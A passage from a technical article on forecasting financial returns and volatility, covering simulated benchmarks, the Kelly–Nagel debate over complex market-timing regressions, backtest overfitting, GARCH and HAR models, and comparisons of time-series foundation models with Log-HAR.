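| Self-exciting jumps, moderate clustering | 1.025 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.757 | 0.826 |
| Sparse jumps with heavy tails | 0.781 | 0.576 | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.769 |

The AR(1) model had the smallest error in 27 of the 30 settings, and other linear models had the smallest in the remaining three. The margins were usually small. PatchTST, a transformer that cuts the series into patches as TimesFM does, had a median error 1.4% larger than the AR(1) model's. Autoformer and FEDformer did much worse. Both are designed to detect seasonal cycles, which these simulated returns do not have.

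### When the best forecast is a constant

The AR(1) model's score of 0.797 may look like a success next to 1.127 for the last-value forecast, but it involves hardly any forecasting. If returns are normally distributed and unpredictable, a forecaster who always predicts their true average scores

$$\frac{E|r_t-\mu|}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.798$$

The last-value forecast should score $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.128, on the same returns. Both results are almost exactly what pure noise would give.

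In the equations for the first three families, the past affects only the variance, and the expected return of each series never changes, so no method can reliably beat a constant forecast. These 15 settings therefore measure how much noise each method fits. PatchTST scores 0.807, about 1% worse than a constant forecast, because it responds to patterns that do not exist. Sun and colleagues describe the task in these families as "robust mean-reversion," which here amounts to forecasting the average.

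Scores from different settings are not comparable either. The AR(1) model scored 0.563 with extreme tails, but those returns are no more predictable than the others. The score is the average absolute error divided by the standard deviation, and it falls because heavy tails raise the standard deviation more than the error. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a constant forecast scores about 0.637.

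Returns in the other three families are somewhat predictable, because each depends partly on the one before. In the setting with persistent regimes, the scores of the AR(1) model and the last-value forecast are consistent with an autocorrelation of about 0.6, which would give an R² of 36%. Daily returns on real shares are much less predictable than that. The AR(1) model also has an advantage here, because the equations that generate the data include the same autoregressive term. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it would beat a transformer if real returns contained a more complicated pattern.

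### How much data the methods need

Sun and colleagues also trained the methods on samples of eight sizes, from 100 to 1,200 steps, and tested them on the same final stretch. On series with volatility clustering or heavy tails, the neural networks improved only until they had about 480 steps, or 40% of the data. This is expected when the best forecast is a constant, because a network has nothing more to learn once it ignores most of the noise.

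Regime switching was the exception, because the networks were still improving at the larger sample sizes. To forecast these returns well, a method has to work out the current state of the market from the returns. Each state lasts for a block of steps, so a sample contains far fewer switches than returns. If the blocks were 20 steps long, 1,200 steps would give only 60 blocks. Even with all the training data, classical linear models had the smallest errors in all five regime-switching settings.

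Six other models forecast the whole distribution of the next return, which matters more when only the variance is predictable. Sun and colleagues scored them on the total return of the 50 series, using a measure that is lower when a forecast puts its probability closer to the outcome. DeepAR did best in 24 of the 30 settings. It is a neural network that forecasts a normal distribution with changing volatility, much as a GARCH model does. TSFlow, which can represent distributions of almost any shape, did better than DeepAR in some settings with regimes or sparse jumps. For sparse jumps with heavy tails, TSFlow scored 0.81 and DeepAR scored 1.05. The more flexible models needed two to three times as much data to become competitive.

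The comparison did not include a GARCH model or a forecast from the true equations. Either would have shown how close DeepAR came to the best possible score in the GARCH settings. Simulations are unusually well suited to measuring this gap because the true process is known.

### Twelve thousand coefficients from twelve months

These simulation results agree with the earlier rule that every coefficient estimated from noisy data makes forecasts worse. A prominent counterargument is that the rule does not hold for very large models. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) fitted up to 12,000 coefficients to only 12 months of data in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024) and reported good results in timing the US stock market.

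They started with 15 predictors, including dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the previous month's market return, and turned them into thousands of random features. To make each feature, a computer draws a new random weight for each predictor, adds up the weighted predictors and takes the sine or cosine of the total. For example, if two predictors have values of 1.0 and −0.5 and their random weights are 0.3 and 1.4, the weighted sum is −0.4 and its sine is −0.39. The features contain no new data, but a linear regression on thousands of them can fit almost any curved relationship between the predictors and the next return.

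With 12,000 coefficients and 12 returns, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Ridgeless regression uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For example, if the data are a single month with a return of 2% and two features, both equal to 1, coefficients of 2 and 0 fit perfectly, as do 5 and −3, but ridgeless regression uses 1 and 1. With 100 features equal to 1, every coefficient is 0.02. The forecast for the next month then depends on how closely its features resemble the first month's. It is 2% if they are all 1 again and zero if half of them have changed to −1.

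Forecasts are worst when the regression has about as many coefficients as observations. Only one set of coefficients then fits perfectly, and some of them may be huge. Adding more features allows more sets to fit perfectly, so the smallest one shrinks and the forecasts become less erratic. Machine learning researchers call this second improvement double descent.

Kelly (2025), presenting this research in *The Virtue of Complexity*, recommends using as many features as an analyst can compute. In the theory behind this advice, adding features raises the expected return of a market-timing strategy because the model comes closer to the true relationship. The proof assumes that all features are equally informative on average and that total predictability is fixed. In *Virtue of Complexity*, a seminar presentation on the dispute, 양 (2025) explains that the Sharpe ratio rises with complexity when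 the model omits some relevant signals. When the model already includes all of them, the ratio tends to fall as the number of signals grows relative to the data.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the regression on real data from 1926 to 2020. Each month, they fitted it to the previous 12 months and invested in the market in proportion to the forecast. The annual Sharpe ratio rose with the number of features and reached about 0.4. Kelly attributes most of this to market timing and reports a t-statistic of 2.9 for the part of the return that holding the market could not explain.

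This result conflicts with the earlier sample-size calculations, in which it took decades of data to detect even a real predictor. Dividend yields and interest rates also change slowly, so 12 months may cover only a small part of their range.

### A weighted average of the last twelve returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money but argues that the regression learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data. Whatever the number of features, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns used for fitting:

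$$\hat r_{t+1} = w_1 r_t + w_2 r_{t-1} + \dots + w_{12}\, r_{t-11}$$

The weights depend only on the predictors. A past return gets a large weight if the predictors leading up to it were similar to today's. With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is approximately

$$e^{-2d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the 15 predictors in one month and those in the other. Similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 1.5. The regression then adjusts the weights because the 12 months also resemble one another.

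The method makes sense with a long record. If dividend yields are high today, it finds earlier periods with high yields, perhaps decades ago, and averages the returns that followed. With only 12 months to choose from, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because the predictors move slowly. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to the latest returns. It tends to be positive after the market has risen and negative after the market has fallen, so the strategy is a form of momentum investing.

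The weights also change with the volatility of the predictors. If the typical monthly change in the predictors doubles, a distance of 0.5 becomes a distance of 1, and similarity falls from 0.61 to 0.14. The forecast moves toward zero, so the strategy takes a smaller position. According to Nagel, the strategy reduced its investment before recessions because the predictors became more volatile. Kelly and colleagues had noticed these reductions and interpreted them as something the model had learned.

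To test this explanation, Nagel built a strategy that uses no regression. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the sum by the average variance of the predictors over the same 12 months. Nagel measured performance by the information ratio, which is the Sharpe ratio of a strategy's return after removing the part explained by its average exposure to the market. The simple strategy had a ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the regression with 12,000 features. When Nagel accounted for the simple strategy as well as the market, the regression's extra return fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

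Nagel chose the simple rule after seeing the regression's weights, so its higher ratio is not independent evidence that the strategy is good. It does show that the result didn't require 12,000 features. Both strategies made almost all their gains before 1980, which is another reason to doubt that either would help an investor now.

A smaller part of the original result came from rescaling. Kelly and colleagues divided each return by the market's volatility over the previous 12 months before forecasting it. Suppose the expected return is always 0.68% a month. Dividing it by a volatility of 2% gives 0.34, and dividing it by 4% gives 0.17. The rescaled return is therefore partly predictable even though the expected return never changes. Nagel calculated that this effect alone could produce a monthly R² of about 0.43%. Without the rescaling, the information ratio of the original strategy fell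 from 0.30 to 0.26.

### Artificial returns that reverse

The real market happened to have some momentum, so history alone cannot show whether the regression detected the momentum or assumed it. Nagel changed the returns to find out. He added a simulated series in which a rise tends to be followed by a fall over the next two months:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \xi_t - 0.2\,\xi_{t-1} - 0.2\,\xi_{t-2}$$

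Here $r_t$ is the real return and $\xi_t$ is a random shock with a standard deviation of 10%. He left all the predictors unchanged except the lagged market return and reran the regression.

The regression kept giving positive weights to recent returns, although a method that had learned about momentum from the original data should have stopped following it. The regression's information ratio fell to −0.19, with a t-statistic of −1.8, compared with a ratio of −0.43 for the simple momentum rule.

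The test was difficult. The added series was about twice as volatile as the market, and its autocorrelation was about −0.15 at one month and −0.19 at two. An autocorrelation estimated from 12 returns has a standard error of about 0.29, so no method could reliably have detected the reversals within a single window. But a method that detects nothing should earn roughly zero on average, so the loss is better explained by a fixed tendency to follow recent returns.

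Nagel's second experiment kept the real returns and replaced the predictors with artificial ones. He fitted a first-order autoregression to each predictor, randomly reversed the signs of its shocks, and rebuilt the series from them. The artificial predictors were as persistent as the originals and were volatile at the same times, but they had lost most of the information about future returns. The regression's information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. It should have fallen sharply if the regression had been using that information.

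*Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly and Malamud, 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar test. As Nagel describes it, the test used false predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but unrelated to returns, and the strategy stopped working. Nagel attributes this to the constant volatility of the shocks to the false predictors. The test therefore removed both any real information and the changes in position size that had helped the original strategy.

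Together, the two tests suggest that the timing of volatility in the predictors mattered but the direction of their movements mostly did not. Volatility may also be information, and Nagel acknowledges that reversing signs does not remove it. The experiments still count against the claim that the regression learned from returns to reduce its position in volatile periods, because it does so whether or not that has paid off in the previous 12 months.

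### What twelve months could teach even an ideal model

Nagel also simulated a market to see how well such a regression could do when the only obstacles are noise and a short sample. Returns in this market depend on many independent predictors, and the analyst observes all of them and uses the right equation. The predictable part makes up one sixth of the variance of monthly returns, and someone who knew every coefficient could earn a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.3. Kelly and colleagues had used nearly the same setup to illustrate their theory.

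Nagel's formula gives the following yearly Sharpe ratios for an analyst who estimates the coefficients from 12 months:

| Number of predictors | With noise | Without any noise |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| 1,200 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Kelly and colleagues reported performance with 12,000 features that is far above the formula's limit of 0.02. Even without noise, the ratio would be only 0.11. An analyst with twelve observations can learn only 12 combinations of the coefficients. A short sample therefore reveals less of the true relationship if that relationship is complicated.

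Discarding old data cannot add information to the last 12 months, even if relationships change, which is the usual reason for choosing a short window. If the true monthly R² were 0.5% instead of 17%, the highest possible Sharpe ratio in Nagel's setup would be about 0.24, and an analyst with 12 months of data and 1,200 predictors would earn practically nothing.

The formula is too pessimistic about the actual regression because it treats the predictors as independent. Kelly and colleagues made all 12,000 features from the same 15 variables, so many of them are closely related and the regression has fewer separate things to learn. Kelly and Malamud discuss this as the difference between "nominal" and "effective" complexity. If the effective complexity is low, however, the strategy's success is not good evidence that modelling complicated relationships helps.

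Nagel finds the case for large models more plausible when they rank many stocks against each other than when they time the market, since thousands of returns a month can reduce the noise. In earlier research that applied random features to individual stocks, Sharpe ratios were higher with 360 months of training data than with 12, as they should be if the model is learning. In the market-timing study, however, 12 months worked better than longer windows.

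### Other criticisms and the reply

Nagel summarizes several other objections. One, from Berk (2023), is that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random weights, and an investor could not have earned this average. Nagel found that the choice of weights makes very little difference when there are thousands of features, so this objection matters mainly for the smaller models.

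When Buncic (2025) averaged the forecasts from the different sets of weights before measuring performance, larger models no longer did better than smaller ones. According to 양, Buncic also added a constant to the regression, and with both changes, simple models had the higher Sharpe ratios.

Kelly and Malamud reply that the average of many small models is effectively a large model, and that simple models did much worse on other measures, such as the information ratio. The first point is a reasonable answer to Buncic's comparison, but it makes the claim for complexity less distinctive, because the backtests of the equity premium had already shown that averaging simple forecasts works by reducing noise.

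They defend leaving out the constant by arguing that it would let the regression follow momentum, which is already well known. A constant fitted to the last 12 months does follow the average return over that period, but if Nagel is right, the regression follows momentum even without one.

Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) developed a theory in which measurement errors in predictors can make the Sharpe ratio fall as the model grows, and they found the same pattern after adding enough noise to real predictors. Kelly and Malamud respond that this is a special case of the original theory, that enough noise will ruin any model, and that performance on the unaltered data still improves with complexity. Their reply is fair up to a point, because the experiment shows what measurement error could do but not how much of it the original predictors contain.

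Fallahgoul (2025) used learning theory to calculate how much data a model needs when the signal is weak. By these calculations, a model cannot learn complex relationships from samples as short as those Kelly and colleagues used. This supports Nagel's conclusion by a different method.

Kelly and Malamud give three answers to Nagel. The first is the test with false predictors. The second is that it is unsurprising for a model to miss a pattern when someone changes the returns but leaves the predictors alone. The third is that Nagel's simple rule is a form of distillation, in which a small model imitates a large one. On this view, the large model found the strategy and the simple rule copied it.

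The distillation argument would be stronger if the large model had found a different strategy in different data, but in the artificial market with reversals it produced the same kind of strategy and lost money. The second answer explains why the regression might have failed to profit from reversals, but not why it kept following momentum.

In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Kelly and Malamud maintain that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings." They add new results on combining many complex models and stress the limits to learning, the idea behind Chen and colleagues' lower bound on predictability. Their theory can be correct without explaining the 12-month result, since it describes what happens as the numbers of features and observations both become large. Nagel's explanation of that result fits the evidence better.

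Kelly also reports that Sharpe ratios rise with complexity for bonds, commodities, currencies and foreign shares. This makes luck in a single market a less likely explanation. But momentum could also have been profitable in those markets, so the results do not show whether the higher ratios come from learning or from momentum.

### The best of many useless strategies

A t-statistic of 2.9 would be convincing if researchers had tried only one strategy, but they usually try many and report the best, a problem known as backtest overfitting. Simulation is a good way to see its effect because the researcher can generate data in which every strategy is useless.

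Suppose a computer generates 1,000 strategies whose returns are random, independent and zero on average, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Their annualized Sharpe ratios, measured over $T$ years, vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.45 for five years. Each strategy therefore has about a 2% chance of a five-year ratio above 0.9, so about 20 of the 1,000 would exceed it.

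For $N$ strategies, the expected value of the highest ratio is approximately

$$E[\max S] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left[(1-g)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + g\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

where $g$ is about 0.577, $e$ is about 2.718 and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. More exact calculations give these expected maximums:

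| Useless strategies tried | 5 years of data | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 1.22 | 0.70 |

When 1,000 useless strategies are tested on five years of data, the best has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.45, more than three times the stock market's, but its expected ratio over the next five years is zero. Its t-statistic in the test would be about 3.2, which a single useless strategy would reach only about once in 1,700 attempts.

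Fresh data solve the problem only if researchers use them sparingly. If they tested the ten best strategies on five years of new data and again reported the best one, its expected ratio would be 0.69, even though none of the ten has any skill.

Most researchers try variations on one idea, and these have similar returns, which reduces the effect of selection. If every pair of strategies has a correlation of 0.9, the expected maximum Sharpe ratio among 1,000 strategies over five years is 0.46, compared with 1.45 if they were independent. Four independent strategies would give about the same maximum as the 1,000 correlated ones. The number of trials reported in a study is therefore hard to interpret, because the number of effectively independent trials can be much smaller.

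By the same calculation, the best of 250 independent useless strategies would have an expected t-statistic of about 2.8, which is what Nagel obtained when he reproduced the original market-timing test. There is no evidence that Kelly and colleagues tried that many strategies, but all the researchers studying the same stock market data together easily could have. Gu and colleagues' ratio of 2.45 over 30 years corresponds to a t-statistic of about 13, which is too high to plausibly come from picking the best of many useless strategies.

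### Choosing the equations

The researcher decides how much predictability a simulated market contains, so the simulation cannot show how much a real market contains. The examples of Nagel and of Kelly and colleagues assume that one sixth of the variance of monthly returns is predictable. That is much more than return forecasts have achieved in backtests, though it is close to the lower bound that Chen and colleagues proposed.

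The ranking of methods also depends on the equations used to simulate the data. Sun and colleagues caution that a different process, such as a stochastic volatility model, could change their rankings. Trees and neural networks would probably do better on a benchmark with strong interactions between predictors, just as an AR(1) model does better on one with an autoregressive term. Real returns may combine several of these mechanisms in ways that nobody has simulated.

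These artificial markets have no competing traders, so a pattern in the equations persists no matter how many methods detect it. In a real market, competition might remove the pattern. A researcher could add simulated traders but would then have to assume how quickly they learn and how much money they invest.

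## Backtests of volatility forecasts

Backtests score volatility forecasts against an estimate made from prices, because researchers know the true volatility only in a simulation. For years most researchers used a very noisy estimate, which made good volatility forecasts look almost worthless.

### Why GARCH seemed to forecast badly

Researchers usually used the squared daily return to estimate a day's variance. In *Answering the Skeptics*, Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) tested GARCH(1,1) forecasts against this estimate. They fitted the model to five years of daily changes in the dollar's exchange rates with the German mark and the Japanese yen, then forecast the variance of each of the next 260 weekdays, starting in October 1992. When they regressed the squared returns on the forecasts, the R² was 4.7% for the mark and about 2.5% for the yen. Earlier studies of shares, bonds and currencies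 had found similar values, and some researchers had concluded that volatility models were of little practical use.

The squared return is right on average but very unreliable on any one day. If the true variance is 1 and returns are normally distributed, the squared return will be below 0.1 on a quarter of days and above 2.7 on a tenth of them. Even a forecaster who knew each day's variance exactly would have a low R²:

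$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\sigma_t^2)}{\text{Var}(r_t^2)} = \frac{E[\sigma_t^4] - E[\sigma_t^2]^2}{\kappa\,E[\sigma_t^4] - E[\sigma_t^2]^2} < \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the shocks. Normal shocks have a kurtosis of 3, so R² cannot exceed one third. Fatter tails lower the ceiling. With the eight degrees of freedom that Bollerslev estimated for the pound, kurtosis is 4.5 and the ceiling is 22%.

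Realistic values are lower still. If GARCH(1,1) is exactly right, R² against squared returns is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1-\beta^2-2\alpha\beta}$$

For a perfectly specified model, this gives an R² of 14% with the coefficients in the earlier worked example, 6.4% with Andersen and Bollerslev's estimates for the mark and 9.6% with their estimates for the yen. An R² of 4.7% for the mark is therefore close to what such a model should achieve.

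### Realized volatility

As a remedy, Andersen and Bollerslev measured each day's variance from returns within the day. Suppose a share rises 1%, falls 1%, rises 1% and falls 1%, ending almost where it started. Its daily return is about zero, so squaring that return gives a variance of about zero despite the four moves. The four squared returns add up to 4, which gives a realized volatility of √4, or 2%.

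Merton's formula for constant volatility gives a standard error of 141% of the true variance when variance is estimated from a single daily return, 16% when it is estimated from the 78 five-minute returns in a US stock-market session, and 8% when it is estimated from the 288 five-minute returns in a full day of currency trading.

Andersen and Bollerslev scored the same GARCH forecasts against variance measured in four ways. They also simulated a market in which volatility had random shocks of its own, using coefficients implied by their GARCH estimates:

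| Returns used to measure each day's variance | Mark, actual R² | Mark, simulated R² | Yen, actual R² | Yen, simulated R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 daily return | 4.7% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| 3 eight-hour returns | 13.3% | 15.1% | 9.5% | 19.8% |
| 24 hourly returns | 33.1% | 38.3% | 23.7% | 41.9% |
| 288 five-minute returns | 47.9% | 48.3% | 39.2% | 48.8% |

Each currency's forecasts are the same in every row, so the increase in R² comes entirely from better measurement. In the simulations, R² against the true variance was 49.5% for both currencies, so these GARCH forecasts left about half of the day-to-day variation unexplained. The R² measured with five-minute returns was close to 49.5%.

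This R² is the squared correlation between forecast and outcome. Unlike the out-of-sample R² used for returns, it does not fall when forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

Very short intervals bring back the problem of prices that bounce between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. Suppose each recorded price has an independent error of 0.01% and true daily volatility is 1%. Over a stock-market session, the errors add less than 2% to the variance measured from five-minute returns, but nearly double the variance measured from five-second returns. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) describes five minutes as the standard compromise.

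### Scoring errors in variance

Squared error is an awkward score for variance forecasts because a few turbulent days can dominate the average. Many researchers prefer the QLIKE loss, short for quasi-likelihood:

$$L = \frac{v^2}{f} - \ln\frac{v^2}{f} - 1$$

where $v$ is realized volatility and $f$ is the variance forecast. The loss is zero when they agree. Apart from a scale factor and terms that do not involve the forecast, it is the normal likelihood score used to fit GARCH models, with the sign reversed and realized variance in place of the squared return.

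QLIKE punishes forecasts that are too low more heavily than forecasts that are too high. Suppose realized volatility is 2%, so the variance is 4:

| Volatility forecast | Variance forecast | Error in volatility | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | −1 point | 1.61 |
| 2% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 9 | +1 point | 0.26 |

The first term causes the asymmetry because it grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, while the logarithm grows only slowly when the forecast is too high. This suits risk managers, for whom underestimating volatility is usually the more expensive mistake.

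QLIKE depends only on the ratio of realized variance to the forecast, so a forecast of half the realized variance gets the same loss in a calm month as in a crash. Patton showed in 2011 that noise in the variance measure does not change which of two forecasts has the lower expected QLIKE loss, provided the measure is right on average. With a noisier measure, however, it takes more data to tell the two forecasts apart.

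### Does anything beat GARCH(1,1)?

With a better measure of volatility, researchers could compare volatility models properly. In *A forecast comparison of volatility models*, Hansen and Lunde (2005) tested 330 ARCH-family models on the mark-dollar exchange rate and IBM shares. About 16 of 330 independent comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by luck alone, so they used a test that accounts for the search across all the models.

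Hansen and Lunde (2005) found no evidence that any of the more complicated models they tested beat GARCH(1,1) at forecasting the volatility of the deutschmark-dollar exchange rate. For IBM stock, GARCH(1,1) was clearly worse than models such as GJR and EGARCH, which let price falls raise volatility more than price rises do.

The difference makes sense because a company's debt can make its share price more volatile after a fall. A fall in the mark against the dollar is also a rise in the dollar against the mark, so there is no obvious reason for one direction to matter more. The exchange-rate result is weaker evidence than the IBM result, because failing to find a better model does not prove that none exists. All the models came from one family and used mainly daily returns, so the comparison left open whether intraday data could improve the forecasts themselves.

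### The HAR model

Corsi (2009), in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, proposed what is now the standard way to forecast with intraday data. The heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, is an ordinary linear regression of tomorrow's realized volatility on its averages over the last day, week and month:

$$v_{t+1} = c + \beta_d\, v_t + \beta_w\, \bar v_t^{(5)} + \beta_m\, \bar v_t^{(22)} + e_{t+1}$$

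Here $\bar v_t^{(5)}$ and $\bar v_t^{(22)}$ are the averages of realized volatility over the last 5 and 22 trading days. Corsi reasoned that markets contain traders with different horizons. Some speculators trade within the day, other investors adjust their positions weekly, and pension funds and insurers may do so once a month or less. Short-term traders react to changes in long-term volatility, but long-term investors largely ignore day-to-day changes.

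The model also works as a compact statistical description, whether or not that explanation is correct, because it uses 22 days of history with only four coefficients. If the coefficients were, for example, 0.35 for the day, 0.35 for the week and 0.25 for the month, the latest day would get a total weight of 43%, each of the four days before it about 8%, and each of the remaining 17 about 1%.

An example shows why intraday data help. Volatility has been 1% for months when a rumor sends a share sharply up and down. It closes unchanged, but its realized volatility for the day is 3%. With the coefficients above and a constant of 0.05, the HAR forecast for the next day is

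$$0.05 + 0.35 \times 3 + 0.35 \times 1.4 + 0.25 \times 1.09 \approx 1.86\%$$

The GARCH model from the earlier worked example would use only the daily return of zero. Its forecast would fall from 1% to 0.96%.

A squared return is such a noisy measure of the day's variance that GARCH's fitted weight on it, α, is typically below 0.1, so the forecast responds only weakly to each new return. A HAR model can put much more weight on the latest day because it uses realized volatility, a far more precise measure. Corsi cites earlier research in which models fitted directly to realized volatility forecast much better out of sample than GARCH and stochastic volatility models.

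HAR also reproduces the slow decay in the autocorrelation of volatility, although it is not a true long-memory model. Corsi builds on a finding by LeBaron (2001) that the sum of three ordinary autoregressions can look like long memory. For example, if 45% of the autocorrelation at a lag of one day decays by 30% a day, 25% by 3% a day and 30% by 0.2% a day, the total falls to 0.50 of its one-day value at a lag of 10 days, 0.26 at 100 days and 0.18 at 250 days. The power law in the earlier table gave 0.50, 0.25 and 0.19.

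### Where GARCH forecasts fail

Any model based on past returns misses the first day of a sudden shock. In Andersen and Bollerslev's test year, from October 1992 to September 1993, a few sharp movements in the yen explain part of the yen's lower R². Without the two days of highest realized volatility, R² rises from 39.2% to 45.6%, much closer to the simulated 48.8%. But a forecaster could not have left those days out, and a good forecast would probably have been most valuable on them.

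It is also difficult to predict how long the effect of a shock will last. GARCH(1,1) has a single rate of decay, so its forecast fades at the same rate after a one-day reaction to a court ruling as it does at the start of a financial crisis. If daily volatility went straight back to 1% after the 4% fall in the earlier example, the model's volatility forecast for the next 22 days was 40% too high.

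Over longer periods the same model can make the opposite mistake. When volatility has one component that fades in days and another that lasts for many months, a decay rate that suits the first few weeks is too fast later on. Better data do not entirely solve this. Realized GARCH models add a realized measure of volatility to the GARCH framework, but *Modeling long memory volatility using realized measures of volatility* (2016) found that the standard version still could not capture long memory. It proposed adding Corsi's daily, weekly and monthly components to the model.

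Long horizons are hard for every method. In Brini's data on 50 assets, forecasts from a HAR model fitted to the logarithm of volatility (Log-HAR) explained an average of 52% of the variation in realized volatility at a horizon of one day, 29% at five days and 6% at 22 days. These figures are for volatility on a single future day. Average volatility over the coming month is usually easier to forecast because some of the daily surprises cancel out.

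### Do neural networks beat HAR?

HAR is linear, so it cannot represent a rule such as "a volatile day matters less if the previous month was calm." In *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2022), Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev tested whether more flexible models do better. They compared regressions with shrunken coefficients, regression trees and neural networks against several versions of HAR, using data on 29 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 2001 to 2017.

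Christensen and colleagues found that machine learning beat the HAR models even though they did little to tune it and gave it only the same daily, weekly and monthly averages as inputs. The gains were larger at longer horizons. They attribute this to the machine-learning forecasts being more persistent and so closer to the long memory of volatility.

According to Brini, neural networks given just the three HAR inputs had a mean squared error only about 5% below HAR's when forecasting one day ahead. Gradient-boosted trees did worse than HAR.

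Branco and colleagues (2024) found that simple linear models were hard to beat after correcting for testing many models at once.

Brini also fitted three learned models to each of 50 assets. The inputs were the HAR averages or, for a recurrent network called an LSTM, the last 22 daily values. All three had higher average losses than Log-HAR at every horizon:

| Model | QLIKE relative to Log-HAR, 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
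|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| Feedforward network | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| LSTM | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Part of the gap at longer horizons comes from how the forecasts were made. The learned models forecast 5 or 22 days ahead in one step, whereas Log-HAR forecast one day at a time and used each forecast as an input to the next. The day-by-day method worked better in these data.

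It is not clear why Brini's networks did so much worse than those of Christensen and colleagues. The amount of training data does not seem to explain the difference. Brini used the latest 1,000 days for each fit and Christensen and colleagues used 2,964, but when Brini trained the earlier study's networks on only 1,000 days, their squared errors still ranged from 5% below Log-HAR's to 1% above. Training for longer did not close the gap either. The studies also used different assets and years, and Brini trained the networks on log volatility while Christensen and colleagues used variance. These results suggest that neural networks can improve slightly on HAR, but that small design choices can eliminate the improvement.

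### Nine foundation models against eight econometric ones

Time series foundation models did poorly on daily returns, which have little pattern. Volatility should suit them better because it is persistent and reverts toward an average, like many of the series used to train them. Brini tested nine of these models without further training.

The data covered 40 US stocks from 2015 to January 2026, and five currency pairs and five futures contracts from 2009. Brini refitted each econometric model, a regression or similar formula, every day to the previous 1,000 days. Most foundation models received the same 1,000 days as input. All the models forecast realized volatility 1, 5 and 22 days ahead.

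Brini divided each model's QLIKE loss by Log-HAR's loss on the same asset and averaged the ratios, so every asset counted equally. A value below 1 means a better forecast than Log-HAR's:

| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| ARMA on log volatility | 1.006 | 1.051 | 1.133 |
| Long-memory version of ARMA | 1.016 | 1.060 | 1.104 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
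| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai-MoE | 1.025 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 1.057 | 1.092 | 1.180 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Six of the nine foundation models did not beat Log-HAR at any horizon. TimesFM 2.5 and Sundial roughly matched it one day ahead and fell behind at longer horizons. Only Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, by 1.1% to 1.6%. TTM is the smallest of the nine, with fewer than a million coefficients, and the only one that is not a transformer.

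A difference of 1.6% is very small. Log-HAR's average one-day QLIKE of 0.194 corresponds to a volatility error of roughly 30%, and a loss 1.6% lower would reduce that error to about 29.8%. For each asset, Brini also identified the models that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one. TTM was among them for all 50 assets at every horizon, but Log-HAR was too for 94% to 100% of the assets.

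Much of TTM's advantage comes from the average level of its forecasts. Most of the models forecast volatility, and Brini squared their forecasts to get variances, which makes the variance forecasts too low. If tomorrow's volatility is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, the best volatility forecast is 1.5%, whose square is 2.25, but the expected variance is 2.5. Realized variance was on average 3% to 72% higher than the squared forecast, depending on the model and horizon, and QLIKE penalizes such errors heavily. TTM's forecasts were among the highest. After Brini corrected the level of every model's forecasts, TTM no longer beat Log-HAR one day or five days ahead, though it remained the most accurate model at 22 days.

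The ranking also depends on the error measure and the input. Under mean squared error, several foundation models were more accurate than Log-HAR. With the logarithm of volatility as input, Sundial's one-day ratio fell to 0.975, better than TTM's, and it beat Log-HAR on 47 of the 50 assets. With that input, no foundation model beat Log-HAR at the longer horizons.

TTM's success does suggest that learning from many series is useful, since this small neural network clearly beat the networks that Brini fitted to one asset at a time. *Time Series Foundation Models for Multivariate Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Marconi, 2025) isolated this effect by training two copies of TTM on the same financial data, one pretrained and the other starting from scratch. Across three forecasting tasks, the pretrained copy did 25% to 50% better when data were scarce and 15% to 30% better when there were more.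 Without any financial training, pretrained TTM also beat naive forecasts of the volatility of the euro–dollar rate 21 days ahead. Specialized models still matched or beat it on two of the three tasks.

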